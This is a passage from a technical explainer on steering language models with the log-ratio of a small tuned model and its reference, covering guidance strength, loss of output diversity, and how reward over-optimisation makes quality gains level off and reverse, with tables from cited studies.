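| Tuned at β = 0.2 | 7.23 | 30.0% | 54.7% |

Raising α strengthens both the benefits and the side effects of tuning, but not necessarily at the same rate. In one case, doubling the penalty kept about 80% of the improvement in truthfulness but only 27% of the damage to arithmetic, so most of the benefit appeared before most of the damage as α rose.

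In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) later tested DeRa at α = 2 on four newer models that they had tuned with DPO. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, again corrected for length, and on Arena-Hard, a harder set of instructions. Setting α = 1 gives the DPO model itself.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, α = 2 | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, α = 2 |
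|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8.4% | 4.5% | 15.6% | 9.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.4% | 4.5% | 11.6% | 19.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.2% | 36.5% | 45.5% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.2% | 28.6% | 26.2% | 36.3% |

Doubling the strength improved both larger models by 8 to 13 points, so extrapolation can help well beyond the 2024 models. The 1.5B model got worse on both tests. The 3B model's results conflict, and its AlpacaEval score may be a mistake, because the paper lists identical scores for the 1.5B and 3B models, both with and without the length correction.

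### Several coefficients at once

Developers often want more than one quality from a model, and the qualities can conflict. A fully helpful answer to a question about stealing a neighbour's guitars is a harmful one. With one expert per quality, steering can mix the log-ratios:

z_L + α [ w (z_help − z_A) + (1 − w) (z_safe − z_A) ]

Here w sets the balance between helpfulness and safety, and α still sets the overall strength. The experts share one reference, so adding a second quality requires only one more model. If each expert is optimal for its own reward at the same β, the whole-response version of this rule gives the same model as training on the weighted sum of the two rewards. If the experts were trained at different values of β, the weights would need rescaling.

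Suppose the helpful expert quadruples a token's probability and the safe expert halves it. At α = 1 and w = 0.5, the token's weight in the large model rises by a factor of 1.41. At w = 0.25, it falls to 0.84 of its original value. A small change in w can therefore turn a favoured token into a disfavoured one.

Mitchell and colleagues tested the mix in 2023. They tuned Llama 2 7B with DPO twice, once on comparisons about helpfulness and once on comparisons about harmlessness, and varied w from 0 to 1 with the overall strength fixed at 1. GPT-4's ratings of helpfulness and harmfulness changed smoothly with w, so an operator could pick any point along the trade-off without further training. Applying the same log-ratios to the 70B model gave a better trade-off than applying them to the 7B model.

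The large model's own scores can have a coefficient too. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) raise the starting model's probabilities to an adjustable power and combine any number of models and rewards, each with its own weight. Weights can be negative, which is useful if a reward turns out to favor worse responses.

The extra coefficient separates two effects that α combines. Raising α gives the pair more influence relative to the large model, and it also makes the totals larger, which tends to concentrate probability on a few tokens. At α = 4 in the four-token example, D has a probability of 0.72. Giving the large model's log-probabilities a weight of 0.25 and the log-ratio a weight of 1 keeps the same four-to-one balance, but the four probabilities become 0.10, 0.34, 0.13 and 0.44. The tokens keep their ranking, but the distribution is less concentrated.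 As with a high temperature, the drawback is that poor tokens also gain probability.

### Building the adjustment into one model

DeRa needs two full models in memory. In *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025) fit both into one. A language model is a stack of layers, each transforming the output of the one below. The researchers copy the bottom layer, insert the copy underneath the stack and set some of its weights to zero, so that it initially passes its input through unchanged. They then train only this new layer with DPO.

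During generation, the text takes two routes through the model, one through the new layer and one around it. Both routes use the same upper layers, but each produces its own logits, which the software combines as in DeRa. Merging the routes earlier would save computation, but Zhu and colleagues found that it often made the model repeat exclamation marks. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the method trained 222 million weights instead of 7.3 billion and took 50 minutes instead of three and a half hours. It doubles the memory needed to store calculations about the text so far and slows generation.

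The single model behaved much like a steered pair:

| α | Arena-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | Arena-Hard, Qwen 2.5 7B | Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic, Qwen 2.5 7B | MT-Bench second turn, Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6% | 8.3% | 57.0% | 82.2% | 7.01 |
| 0.5 | 14.0% | 30.5% | 60.1% | 77.8% | 7.53 |
| 1 | 24.4% | 45.1% | 60.7% | 72.7% | 6.70 |
| 1.5 | 29.8% | 50.8% | 57.9% | 69.0% | 5.94 |
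| 2 | 34.3% | 50.3% | 54.7% | 65.5% | 5.58 |

On Qwen, the first 0.5 increase in α raised the Arena-Hard score by 22 points and the last lowered it by half a point, while arithmetic scores fell throughout. On Llama, arithmetic scores rose until α = 1 and then fell. The best guidance strength therefore depends on the model as well as the task, even with the same preference data.

The drop in second-turn scores in the later *Flexible Realignment* paper probably comes from confining all of the tuning to one layer. Zhu and colleagues attribute it to the preference data, which contained only single-turn exchanges. But the fully tuned Qwen 7B model learned from the same data and scored 7.80 on the second turn, and DeRa at α = 2 raised that to 8.28.

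The same paper uses the adjustment to control the length of a model's reasoning. The team trained the added layer of a 7B DeepSeek reasoning model on short solutions, so that α = 0 gives long reasoning and α = 1 gives short answers. Most of the change happened around α = 0.5. Negative values made the model reason for longer and raised its average accuracy on three mathematics tests by nearly 4%.

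An operator who needs only one guidance strength can avoid the extra computation of running several models by training a single model to match their combined output. Zhu and colleagues combined a 1.5B DeepSeek reasoning model with DeepScaleR, a version of it that other researchers had tuned with 3,800 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. They then trained the original DeepSeek model to match the combined output at a chosen α, which took only 200 steps with 16 examples each.

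| α | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 30.0% | 80.2% | – |
| 0.5 | 38.3% | 83.7% | 17% |
| 1 (DeepScaleR itself) | 37.5% | 85.2% | 34% |
| 1.5 | 41.3% | 85.2% | 37% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 85.0% | 42% |
| 5 | 31.3% | 84.0% | 48% |
| 10 | 29.6% | 81.6% | 51% |

AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the accuracy peak at α = 1.5 amounts to about one extra problem. The trend at larger values of α is clearer. DeepScaleR's tuning had made the model both more accurate and more concise, but extrapolation kept shortening the answers up to α = 10, long after accuracy had begun to fall.

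## Why strong guidance makes outputs more alike

In the four-token example, steering at α = 8 gives token D a probability of 0.98, so nearly every sample is the same. A large α has this effect whatever the pair learned, because it concentrates probability on the few tokens with the highest log-ratios. If tuning made the expert's outputs less varied, the log-ratio also carries some of that loss of variety over to the large model.

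### What counts as variety

Measures of diversity can give conflicting results for the same text. Suppose a user asks two models for a pet suggestion three times each. One answers "Get a dog", "Adopt one puppy" and "Choose some hound", which is nine different words for one idea. The other answers "Get a dog", "Get a cat" and "Get a fish", which is five different words for three ideas. The first model scores higher than the second on a measure based on wording, but lower on one based on meaning.

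| Measure | How it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Averages the entropy of the next-token distribution over the response | Counts synonyms and alternative spellings as variety |
| Distinct n-grams | Divides the number of different n-word sequences by the length of the text | Rewards paraphrase and gibberish, and usually falls as texts get longer |
| Self-BLEU | Averages how much each response's wording overlaps with the others, so lower means more varied | Rewards paraphrase |
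| Embedding distance | Uses a separate network to turn each response into a list of numbers, then averages the distance between pairs | Can miss a small change that reverses the meaning, such as an added "not" |
| Number of distinct meanings | Groups responses that mean the same thing and counts the groups | Depends on how similar two responses must be to share a group |

All five can describe repeated answers to one prompt or answers to many prompts. A model with one fixed answer to each question has no variety within a prompt but plenty across prompts. A model that opens every reply with the same compliment has lost some variety across prompts, even if the rest of each reply differs. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced both kinds, as Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) recount in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

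More variety isn't always better, because a model that gives six different wrong answers to a sum will score as more diverse than one that always gives the right answer.

### How α changes the entropy

For a single token, we can work out exactly how the entropy responds to α. A small increase in α changes the probability of token w at the rate p_α(w)(s(w) − m), where m is the average log-ratio under p_α. Putting this into the definition of entropy gives

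slope of entropy = −Σ p_α(w) (s(w) − m) log p_α(w) = −Cov(log p_α, s)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive if likelier tokens tend to have higher log-ratios. Since log p_α is log p_L + αs minus a constant, the covariance splits into two parts:

slope of entropy = −Cov(log p_L, s) − α Var(s)

Both terms are calculated under p_α, so they change as α rises. The first term lowers the entropy if the pair favours tokens to which the large model already gives high probability, and raises it if the pair favours tokens to which the large model gives low probability. The second term is multiplied by α and can only lower the entropy.

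In the four-token example, the large model prefers A, while the pair favours B and D:

| α | −Cov(log p_L, s) | −α Var(s) | Slope of entropy | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.28 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 0.37 | −0.49 | −0.12 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 0.37 | −0.60 | −0.22 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 0.25 | −0.44 | −0.18 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 0.03 | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0.11 |

Mild steering makes the output more varied here because it moves probability from the dominant token to less likely tokens. Entropy peaks at about 1.24 nats near α = 0.7. It is still above its starting value at α = 1 but falls below that value by α = 2.

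As α grows further, the entropy approaches zero unless several tokens tie for the highest log-ratio. Tied tokens split the probability in the same proportions as in the large model.

How soon entropy starts to fall depends on how confident the large model was. Suppose it gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, and the pair favours the unlikely one by a log-ratio gap of 1. Entropy then rises until α reaches 4.6, where the two tokens are equally likely. This extra variety could easily be harmful, since a token to which a large model gives a probability of 0.99 is often the right one.

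*Exploring More to Solve More* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) proves the α = 0 case for text diffusion models, which fill in many positions at once and refine them over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Guidance in these models adds a multiple of some signal to the logits at each position, just as steering adds a multiple of the log-ratio. The initial slope of the entropy is minus the covariance between the model's log-probabilities and the signal. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) gives the same formula for any small change to a model's logits and credits it to Cui and colleagues (2025). Applying that formula to p_α instead of the unsteered model gives both terms above.

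Zhang and colleagues use their result to compare common sampling methods. Lowering the temperature amounts to using the model's own logits as the signal. The covariance is then a variance, so entropy always falls. They also analyse classifier-free guidance, which amplifies the difference between a model's predictions with and without a condition such as a prompt. Its initial slope is

Var(z_without) − Cov(z_without, z_with)

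where both terms are calculated under the predictions without the condition. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this kind of guidance usually lowers entropy, and raises it only when the two sets of predictions are poorly matched.

The formula also applies when a large model is steered by its own tuned version. In that case, z_without is the logits of the untuned model (the reference) and z_with is the logits of the tuned one (the expert). If the expert ranks tokens in the same order as the reference but with wider gaps between their logits, entropy falls as soon as guidance strength starts to increase.

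### The expert's lost variety

Steering with an expert can make outputs less varied even if the expert learned nothing about which answers are better. Suppose tuning only made the small model more confident, doubling every gap between its logits. The log-ratio of the expert's probability to the reference's is then, for each token, the reference's own log-probability plus a constant. If the large model makes the same predictions as the reference, steering it at α is the same as sampling from it at a temperature of 1/(1 + α).

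For the continuation of "So long and thanks for" described at the start, α = 1 would correspond to a temperature of 0.5 and α = 9 to a temperature of 0.1. The entropy would drop from 1.21 to 0.93 and then to 0.19, even though the pair would not change the ranking of the words. A real expert changes both its ranking of tokens and its confidence, and the subtraction can't separate the two.

In *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025), Kim, Bae and colleagues measured how much variety preference tuning removes. They tuned Pythia 2.8B, an open model from 2023, on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, using DPO and several other training losses. GPT-4 compared the tuned models' answers with the ones human annotators had preferred.

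| Training | Win rate | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 33.5% | 3.51 | 0.096 | 0.375 |
| DPO | 48.5% | 2.80 | 0.145 | 0.336 |
| DPO with the KL penalty reversed | 34.5% | 3.35 | 0.088 | 0.338 |
| DPO with a chi-squared penalty | 53.5% | 2.37 | 0.134 | 0.279 |
| SBA, the paper's own loss | 57.0% | 3.01 | 0.132 | 0.340 |

DPO lowered entropy by 20% and distinct words by 10%, and raised self-BLEU by half. Reversing the KL penalty, which penalizes a collapse in variety more heavily, preserved most of the entropy but eliminated nearly all of the improvement in win rate.

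In theory, SBA has the same optimum as DPO. It differs only in how strongly each comparison affects the weights, yet it produced better answers and kept more variety than DPO did. Some of DPO's loss of variety must therefore come from how training proceeds rather than from the preferences. A pair trained with SBA might guide a large model better, but Kim and colleagues tested only the tuned models on their own.

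### Which stage of training removes it

How much of this loss of diversity enters the log-ratio depends on which training stages separate the expert from the reference. Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity after each training stage of Olmo 3 7B, whose developers released the model from every stage. They compared 13 versions on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, stories and contested moral questions, and sampled 16 responses to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6.

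The versions belong to three families. Think learned to reason at length from examples written by two other models. Instruct started from Think's first stage and was then trained on a broader mixture of direct answers. RL-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning or DPO. The table shows changes in embedding distance as a percentage of the pretrained model's distance, averaged over the tasks.

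| Family | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

When the tuned and reference models differ only by DPO, the relevant loss is the share of the remaining variety that DPO removed. In Instruct, DPO removed 23 of the remaining 62 points, or 37%. In Think, it removed about 11%, because fine-tuning on two teachers had already removed most of the variety. If the reference is the pretrained model, as in the proxy-tuning experiments with Llama 2 chat models, the log-ratio also includes the loss from supervised fine-tuning, which was the largest loss in both families.

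The comparison doesn't isolate the cause of these differences. Instruct's training data were broader than Think's, but Instruct also started from a model that had already lost much of its variety, and its fine-tuning restored a median of 40% of what was lost. DPO even increased Think's variety slightly on three mathematics and coding tasks.

Most of the lost diversity was in meaning, not wording. Embedding distance fell from 0.32 in the pretrained model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. The Vendi score, which measures the effective number of different responses among the 16 samples, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. On one set of story prompts, Think's embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20 while its score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so measuring only wording would have suggested that tuning made the stories much more diverse.

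Think and Instruct also wrote better stories, each beating the pretrained model in over 97% of comparisons. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the variety but won only about half of its comparisons. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to RL-Zero's training, which did not reward creative writing.

Measuring distance only among correct answers separates useful variety from error. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the lost variety was also missing among correct answers. On a set of short programming problems, the figure was 38%, so most of the loss there came from the model making fewer mistakes.

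They conclude that developers can't undo the collapse during generation alone, partly because switching off Think's reasoning didn't bring the variety back. That conclusion applies to a model whose weights have changed. A frozen pretrained model still has all of its original variety, and setting α to 0 restores it. If the large model has already been post-trained, however, setting α to 0 restores only the variety that remained after that training.

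The prompt format can also make outputs less varied. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that tuned models wrote less varied and lower-quality text when prompted in a conversation format than when asked to continue a passage. This matters for steering when only the expert receives the chat format, as in Liu and colleagues' proxy-tuning experiments.

### The effect of the first few tokens

The entropy of a whole response is the sum of the entropies at each position, each averaged over the texts the model might have written before that position. Steering can therefore reduce variety without making the current token more predictable, by favoring openings that the large model continues in much the same way every time. The formula for a single token leaves out this effect.

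*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures how concentrated a model's output probabilities are using the branching factor, which is the exponential of the average entropy per token. This is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. Over 20 tokens, a branching factor of 2 corresponds to about a million equally likely texts, while 1.2 corresponds to about 38.

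They compared pretrained and tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on tasks such as multiple-choice reasoning, news and stories, with 50 samples per prompt. Tuning typically cut the branching factor to between a half and a fifth of the original. The drop was greatest at the start of a response, where the factor could fall from 12 to 1.2. The factor also tended to fall as a response went on, in both pretrained and tuned models.

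When the team gave a pretrained model a short opening in a tuned model's style, the pretrained model's branching factor dropped quickly too. They suggest that tuning mostly steers a model towards stylistic openings such as "Sure", which lead to predictable continuations that the pretrained model could already produce.

If so, a small pair could remove much of a large model's variety by changing only a few tokens. Proxy-tuning did change the most likely token most often near the start of responses. But Yang and colleagues didn't steer a model with a pair, so no one has measured how much variety is lost this way.

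### Raising the temperature

Raising the temperature increases the entropy of any given next-token distribution that isn't already flat. But it doesn't reverse the effect of guidance, because it weakens the large model's scores as much as the pair's.

In the four-token example at α = 4, a temperature of about 3.2 brings the entropy back to its original 1.14 nats. The probabilities of A, B, C and D are then 0.07, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.48, compared with 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 in the large model. The distribution is as spread out as it was before guidance, but D is still the most likely token.

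A real vocabulary also contains thousands of tokens that would make no sense. Suppose we add a thousand of them to the example, each with a probability of one in a million under the large model and a log-ratio of zero. At α = 4, their combined probability would be below 0.01% at a temperature of 1 but about 74% at a temperature of 3.2. Software can exclude such tokens before sampling, but then raising the temperature can restore variety only among the tokens that remain. Lowering α to about 1.4 instead of raising the temperature would also bring the entropy back to 1.14, and it would keep the combined probability of these tokens below 0.1%.

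Ahmed and Elafifi (2026) tested temperature as a remedy in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*. Their method samples many answers from a model, groups them by meaning and returns the most typical answer from the largest group. This works only if the answers differ. On mathematics problems, the answers did differ, and the method raised the accuracy of three small models by 10 to 29 percentage points.

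On open-ended prompts, nearly all 64 samples from a tuned Qwen 2.5 3B model usually had the same meaning, and the method added at most 0.3 points on a 10-point quality scale. A tuned 7B model from the same family was just as repetitive, while the pretrained 3B model gave varied answers, so the repetition probably came from tuning rather than size. Raising the temperature made the results worse, with a net change of −0.64 points (95% confidence interval −0.93 to −0.37).

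The temperature test used only one small model, and an AI judge gave the scores, although its rankings agreed well with those of two of the researchers. Other evidence supports the test's result. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Verine and colleagues as showing that temperature can't recover variety lost in training, and Zhang and colleagues found that high temperatures made the output of text diffusion models more varied but significantly worse. Yang and colleagues' results help explain why ordinary changes to sampling settings have so little effect on tuned models. If there is only about one plausible next token, there are few good alternatives that a small increase in temperature could make more likely.

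Other methods get variety from different sources. The decoding rule in *Mind the Gap* mixes the pretrained model's predictions back into those of the tuned model, which increased variety in every model tested except Llama 3.1 8B. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) switches between a pretrained model and its tuned version from token to token. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) has the model list distinct options and outside software choose among them at random. The paper reports much better results than earlier methods. Another advantage is that models follow such instructions better as they improve.

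### Experiments that vary the strength

No published experiment appears to have steered a larger language model with a pair of small models at several values of α and measured diversity at each. The closest experiments each lack one of these elements.

The 2021 *DExperts* experiments used an actual pair of small models. Liu and colleagues tried many values of α, but across them they measured only fluency and the strength of the effect. They reported diversity for one value per task. In the test on toxic text, the proportion of distinct two-word sequences among the 25 continuations of each prompt fell from 0.85 to 0.82. Liu and colleagues take such small changes as evidence that steering preserves diversity.

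Their sentiment experiment shows that outputs can become more alike with little change in that measure. They chose 5,000 prompts that GPT-2 Large continued positively about half the time, and steered the model with a pair trained on positive and negative film reviews. At α = 3.2, 95% of the continuations were positive, while distinct two-word sequences fell only from 0.84 to 0.83. The entropy of the sentiment (positive or negative) fell from 0.69 nats to at most 0.21. That narrowing was intended, but a pair that favoured an unwanted trait could spread it just as widely with little effect on the diversity score.

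Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024) varied the strength in *ARGS*, which uses a reward model to score each candidate for the next token. In their main test, LLaMA 7B always chose the token with the highest combined score. Diversity within a single response, measured as the proportion of distinct word sequences, was generally higher with guidance than without it. Always choosing the top token tends to make a model repeat itself, and the reward interrupted those repetitions. This result does not contradict the findings above, because it does not measure how much separate responses differ. Repeated answers to the same prompt would have been identical at every strength, because nothing in the procedure was random.

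In the most useful sweep, Shen and colleagues varied the guidance strength in *LLMdoctor* from 0.2 to 1.4, using a guide and a steered model of about 7 billion parameters each. The win rate against DPO peaked at the standard strength of 0.8. Diversity fell over the whole range, gradually up to 0.8 and more steeply after that. Strengths above 0.8 therefore gave both a lower win rate and less diversity than 0.8, so an operator would have had no reason to use them.

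The size of the loss of diversity is uncertain because Shen and colleagues don't clearly define their diversity score, and they report 0.47 for the standard settings in one experiment and 0.88 in another. When they replaced their method of training the guide with a simpler one, diversity fell from 0.47 to 0.25 and the win rate fell from 61.0% to 52.8%.

They also prove that their training method, if it reaches its optimum, prevents the guide from putting all its probability on one response. This protects the guide's variety but not the steered model's. They prove that as guidance strength grows without limit, the steered model picks the guide's most likely token every time.

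A small pair would behave differently from the expert alone at both ends of the range of guidance strengths. At very high strength in the four-token example, the pair leads to D, while the expert alone would lead to B, its most likely token.

At low strength, guiding with an expert and a reference may preserve more variety than guiding with the expert alone. Two language models usually agree about which tokens are likely, so adding the expert's log-probabilities tends to sharpen the large model's distribution immediately. Subtracting the reference's log-probabilities removes much of that agreement. In the four-token example, the initial slope of entropy against strength is −0.18 with the expert alone and +0.28 with the pair. The steady fall in diversity that Shen and colleagues measured at low strengths may therefore not occur with a pair.

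## Why preference gains level off and then reverse

Raising α can stop improving a model's answers for two reasons. The steered model may already choose the best options almost every time, in which case quality levels off and raising α further only reduces variety. Alternatively, the log-ratio may rank some bad options above good ones, in which case strong guidance moves the model towards the bad ones and quality falls. The average log-ratio rises either way, so an operator can't use it to tell which of the two is happening.

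The four-token example can produce both outcomes. Suppose people rate A 0, B 1 and C 0.3. The table shows the average quality of the guided output for two possible ratings of D, the token with the highest log-ratio.

| α | Average log-ratio | Average quality if D is −0.5 | Average quality if D is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.09 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
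| 4 | 1.19 | −0.09 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 1.37 | −0.47 | 1.00 |

If D is as good as B, doubling α from 4 to 8 adds only 0.01 to quality. If D is bad, steering still helps at first, because most of the probability A loses goes to B. Quality peaks at 0.46 near α = 1.15. Beyond about α = 2.3 it is lower than without steering, and it approaches −0.5 as D gets nearly all the probability.

The rate at which each token's probability changes with α, given earlier, also determines how average quality changes:

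slope of average quality = Cov(quality, s)

with the covariance calculated under p_α. Quality rises as long as better tokens tend to have higher log-ratios among the tokens that the model currently produces. At α = 0, 80% of the probability is on A and B, which the pair ranks correctly. At α = 4, 99% of it is on B and D, which the pair ranks the wrong way round. The log-ratios are the same in both cases, but the mistake matters far more in the second. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, derive the same condition for a version of best-of-n that chooses randomly among its candidates but favours high scores. Its best setting is where the covariance is zero.

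Random errors in the log-ratio don't cause a reversal by themselves. Suppose each response's log-ratio is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. Then half of every gain in the average log-ratio is a real improvement in quality, however large α gets. Quality falls only if the responses with the highest log-ratios are worse, on average, than those with somewhat lower log-ratios.

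### Turning points

Khalaf and colleagues also present a theorem that quality has at most one turning point as guidance gets stronger. They state this for any measure of quality, but it does not hold for all of them. In one counterexample, four responses have log-ratios of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and qualities of 0, 1, 0 and 1, and the large model's probabilities for them are proportional to 1, e⁻³, e⁻¹² and e⁻²⁷. As α rises, the probability moves from each response to the next. Average quality therefore rises from 0.05 at α = 0 to 0.91 at α = 6, falls to 0.09 at α = 12 and rises again to 0.95 at α = 18.

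The theorem does hold if quality has a single peak when responses are ordered by log-ratio. The four-token example meets this condition, since the order is A, C, B, D and the qualities are 0, 0.3, 1 and −0.5. A real pair may well be similar, with log-ratios that are informative over the ordinary range and misleading at the top. But a benchmark averages over many prompts, and if each prompt has its own best α, the combined curve can have more than one peak. An operator who sees quality start to fall has a good reason to stop raising α, but a higher value could still do better.

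A different result would rule out this kind of reversal altogether. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories*, study the plans and instructions that developers give to AI agents, but their formula applies to any guidance that multiplies probabilities by a weight. Divide the possible outputs into good and bad ones. Then

log-odds of a good output with guidance = log-odds without guidance + Γ

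Γ = log(average weight of good outputs) − log(average weight of bad outputs)

Both averages are taken under the unguided model. Wang, Li and colleagues prove that guidance helps if Γ is positive and does harm if it is negative. They add that greater strength changes the size of Γ but never its sign, so it only increases whatever help or harm the guidance already does.

The proof doesn't cover that addition, and the four-token example contradicts it. In steering, the weight is exp(αs). If we count B and C as good and A and D as bad, Γ falls from 0.69 at α = 1 to 0.55 at α = 2, −0.76 at α = 4 and −3.55 at α = 8. The probability of a good token rises from 0.45 without steering to 0.62 at α = 1, then falls to 0.28 at α = 4.

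Γ changes sign because its sign depends on the groups' average log-ratios when guidance is weak, but on the highest log-ratio when guidance is strong. When α is small, Γ is positive because the good group has the higher average, at 0.42 against −0.50. When α is large, Γ is negative because D, the output with the highest log-ratio, is in the bad group. Γ is certain to stay positive only if every good output has a higher log-ratio than every bad one, and a pair of models that accurate would be very unusual.

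The paper's experiments are also inconclusive. In one, an agent answered questions about charts with varying numbers of instructions. When the instructions ignored the evidence, adding more raised the rate of made-up content from 0.20 to nearly 0.90. When they fitted the evidence, the rate stayed near 0.35, although it should have fallen if the claim were correct. The experiment also varied the number of instructions rather than a coefficient on log-ratios.

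### Over-optimisation of reward models

Most evidence about over-optimisation comes from experiments with explicit reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton set the pattern for these experiments in 2022. Because asking people to judge every response would be too expensive, a fixed "gold" reward model replaces them. A second reward model, the proxy, is trained on comparisons labelled by the gold model. The researchers then optimise against the proxy and score the results with the gold model. As optimisation continues, the proxy score keeps rising, but the gold score can start to fall.

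Khalaf and colleagues used this design in 2025 to test best-of-n. They generated responses with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and used 44-million-parameter proxies to select among up to 12,600 responses per prompt. They trained the proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. In some runs, the gold score rose with the number of candidates and then fell. In others, the proxy's scores conflicted with the gold model's from the start, so it was best not to use the proxy at all.

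They also built an artificial case in which the proxy was perfect except among its highest-scoring responses, where a higher score meant lower quality. Even when this reversal affected only the top 5% of 60,000 responses, limiting the strength of selection gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once there were about 50 candidates. Testing the proxy on typical responses would have revealed few errors.

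Selection results like these are relevant to α because best-of-n and guidance can produce almost the same distribution. Khalaf and colleagues find that if best-of-n draws its number of candidates from a Poisson distribution, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the smallest possible for the same average score. The calculation replaces each score with its rank, so it doesn't capture what happens when a few log-ratios are far above the rest. Guidance multiplies those gaps by α, but their size doesn't affect best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores.

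*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found over-optimisation in some settings but not in others. Its judges are language models that write a verdict on which of two texts is better. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, in which the story with more votes counted as better. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. Smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, were trained on its verdicts. Other Qwen3 models were then trained to write stories. Each model wrote two stories at a time, a small judge picked one, and DPO was applied to the result.

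The researchers converted the gold judge's verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The study's most surprising result was that a KL penalty fifty times weaker produced better stories, not just stories that the small judge liked more. Reducing the penalty, β, from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the writer's best gold rating from 357 to 1,122. On the usual Elo scale, a 765-point lead means winning about 99% of comparisons. The improvement was not perfectly steady, since β = 0.02 did slightly better than β = 0.01. The writer also moved further from its starting point, with a KL divergence of roughly 0.9 instead of 0.06.

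Stronger optimisation is therefore not harmful in itself. With that judge, the original penalty had kept the writer well short of any point where gains would reverse. In theory, the same reduction in β corresponds to raising α from 1 to 50, but the result does not support using such a large α. The judge evaluated the writer's newest stories at every step, so training could respond to those judgements. A small pair gets no new judgements, and a large α only amplifies what the pair learned from old comparisons.

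Other runs did show a decline. A writer trained with a 4B judge that wrote out its reasoning before the verdict reached a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501 by the end. Among writers of different sizes trained with this kind of 4B judge for about 460 steps, the two smallest were still near their peak at the end, while the 4B writer peaked around step 320 and the 8B writer around step 130. A more capable model may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, which would be a problem for steering because the large model is usually far more capable than the pair. However, Raychev and colleagues did not test that explanation, and larger writers kept their advantage when the judge gave its verdict without reasoning.

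A larger judge usually helped. With a 4B writer and judges that gave only a verdict, replacing a 4B judge with a 14B one raised the best gold rating from 1,488 to 1,719. A judge's accuracy on fixed pairs of stories predicted the writer's quality less well than the judge's size did. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate at every size but produced the lower peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. One partly trained judge with 79.2% accuracy also trained a better writer than a later version with 82.3%. Researchers usually test a small pair's log-ratio by its ranking accuracy too, and this may be an equally poor guide to how high α can safely go.

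The gold ratings also have limits. The gold judge was trained on votes on human-written stories, not on people's opinions of the stories these models wrote. It also compares individual stories, so it doesn't penalise a writer for repeating itself across stories. In one setting, training was a success judged by the ratings alone, but the highest-rated version of the writer began 94% of its stories with the same line.

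### Why errors grow with guidance strength

The most direct cause is that α multiplies the errors in the log-ratio, which can be largest for tokens to which both small models give low probability. Suppose tuning accidentally raises a token's probability in the small model from 0.0001 to 0.0004. The expert still almost never writes this token, so its own answers don't reveal the error, but the log-ratio is 1.39, the same as D's. If the large model gives the token a probability of 0.01 and the log-ratios of all other tokens are zero, steering raises it to 0.04 at α = 1, 0.14 at α = 2 and 0.72 at α = 4. An equally small change to a common token, from 0.5000 to 0.5003, gives a log-ratio of only 0.0006.

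Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens in a real pair, but there are theoretical reasons to expect poor log-ratios for tokens that training rarely or never covered. Razin and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which every training response is one token long and training changes only the model's last layer. They prove that two tokens that never appeared in the training responses keep equal log-ratios throughout training, even if one is an excellent answer and the other a terrible one. With longer responses, training can push the log-ratio towards the wrong ranking, as it did for paraphrases in their test with sentences of agreement and disagreement.

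Stronger guidance also changes the text that the pair has to evaluate. As α increases, the large model departs further from its usual writing and chooses more tokens that the pair favours, which become part of the context for the next step. After a few questionable choices, the text may resemble neither the large model's usual writing nor the pair's training data. Lin and colleagues tested the DPO log-ratio on unfamiliar datasets, but these contained ordinary responses. The log-ratio is probably less accurate on text that strong guidance has already distorted.

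The token-by-token rule adds an error even when the log-ratios are correct, because it ignores what follows each token. This error may have contributed to the stray numbers and code fragments that PaLM 2 produced at α = 5.

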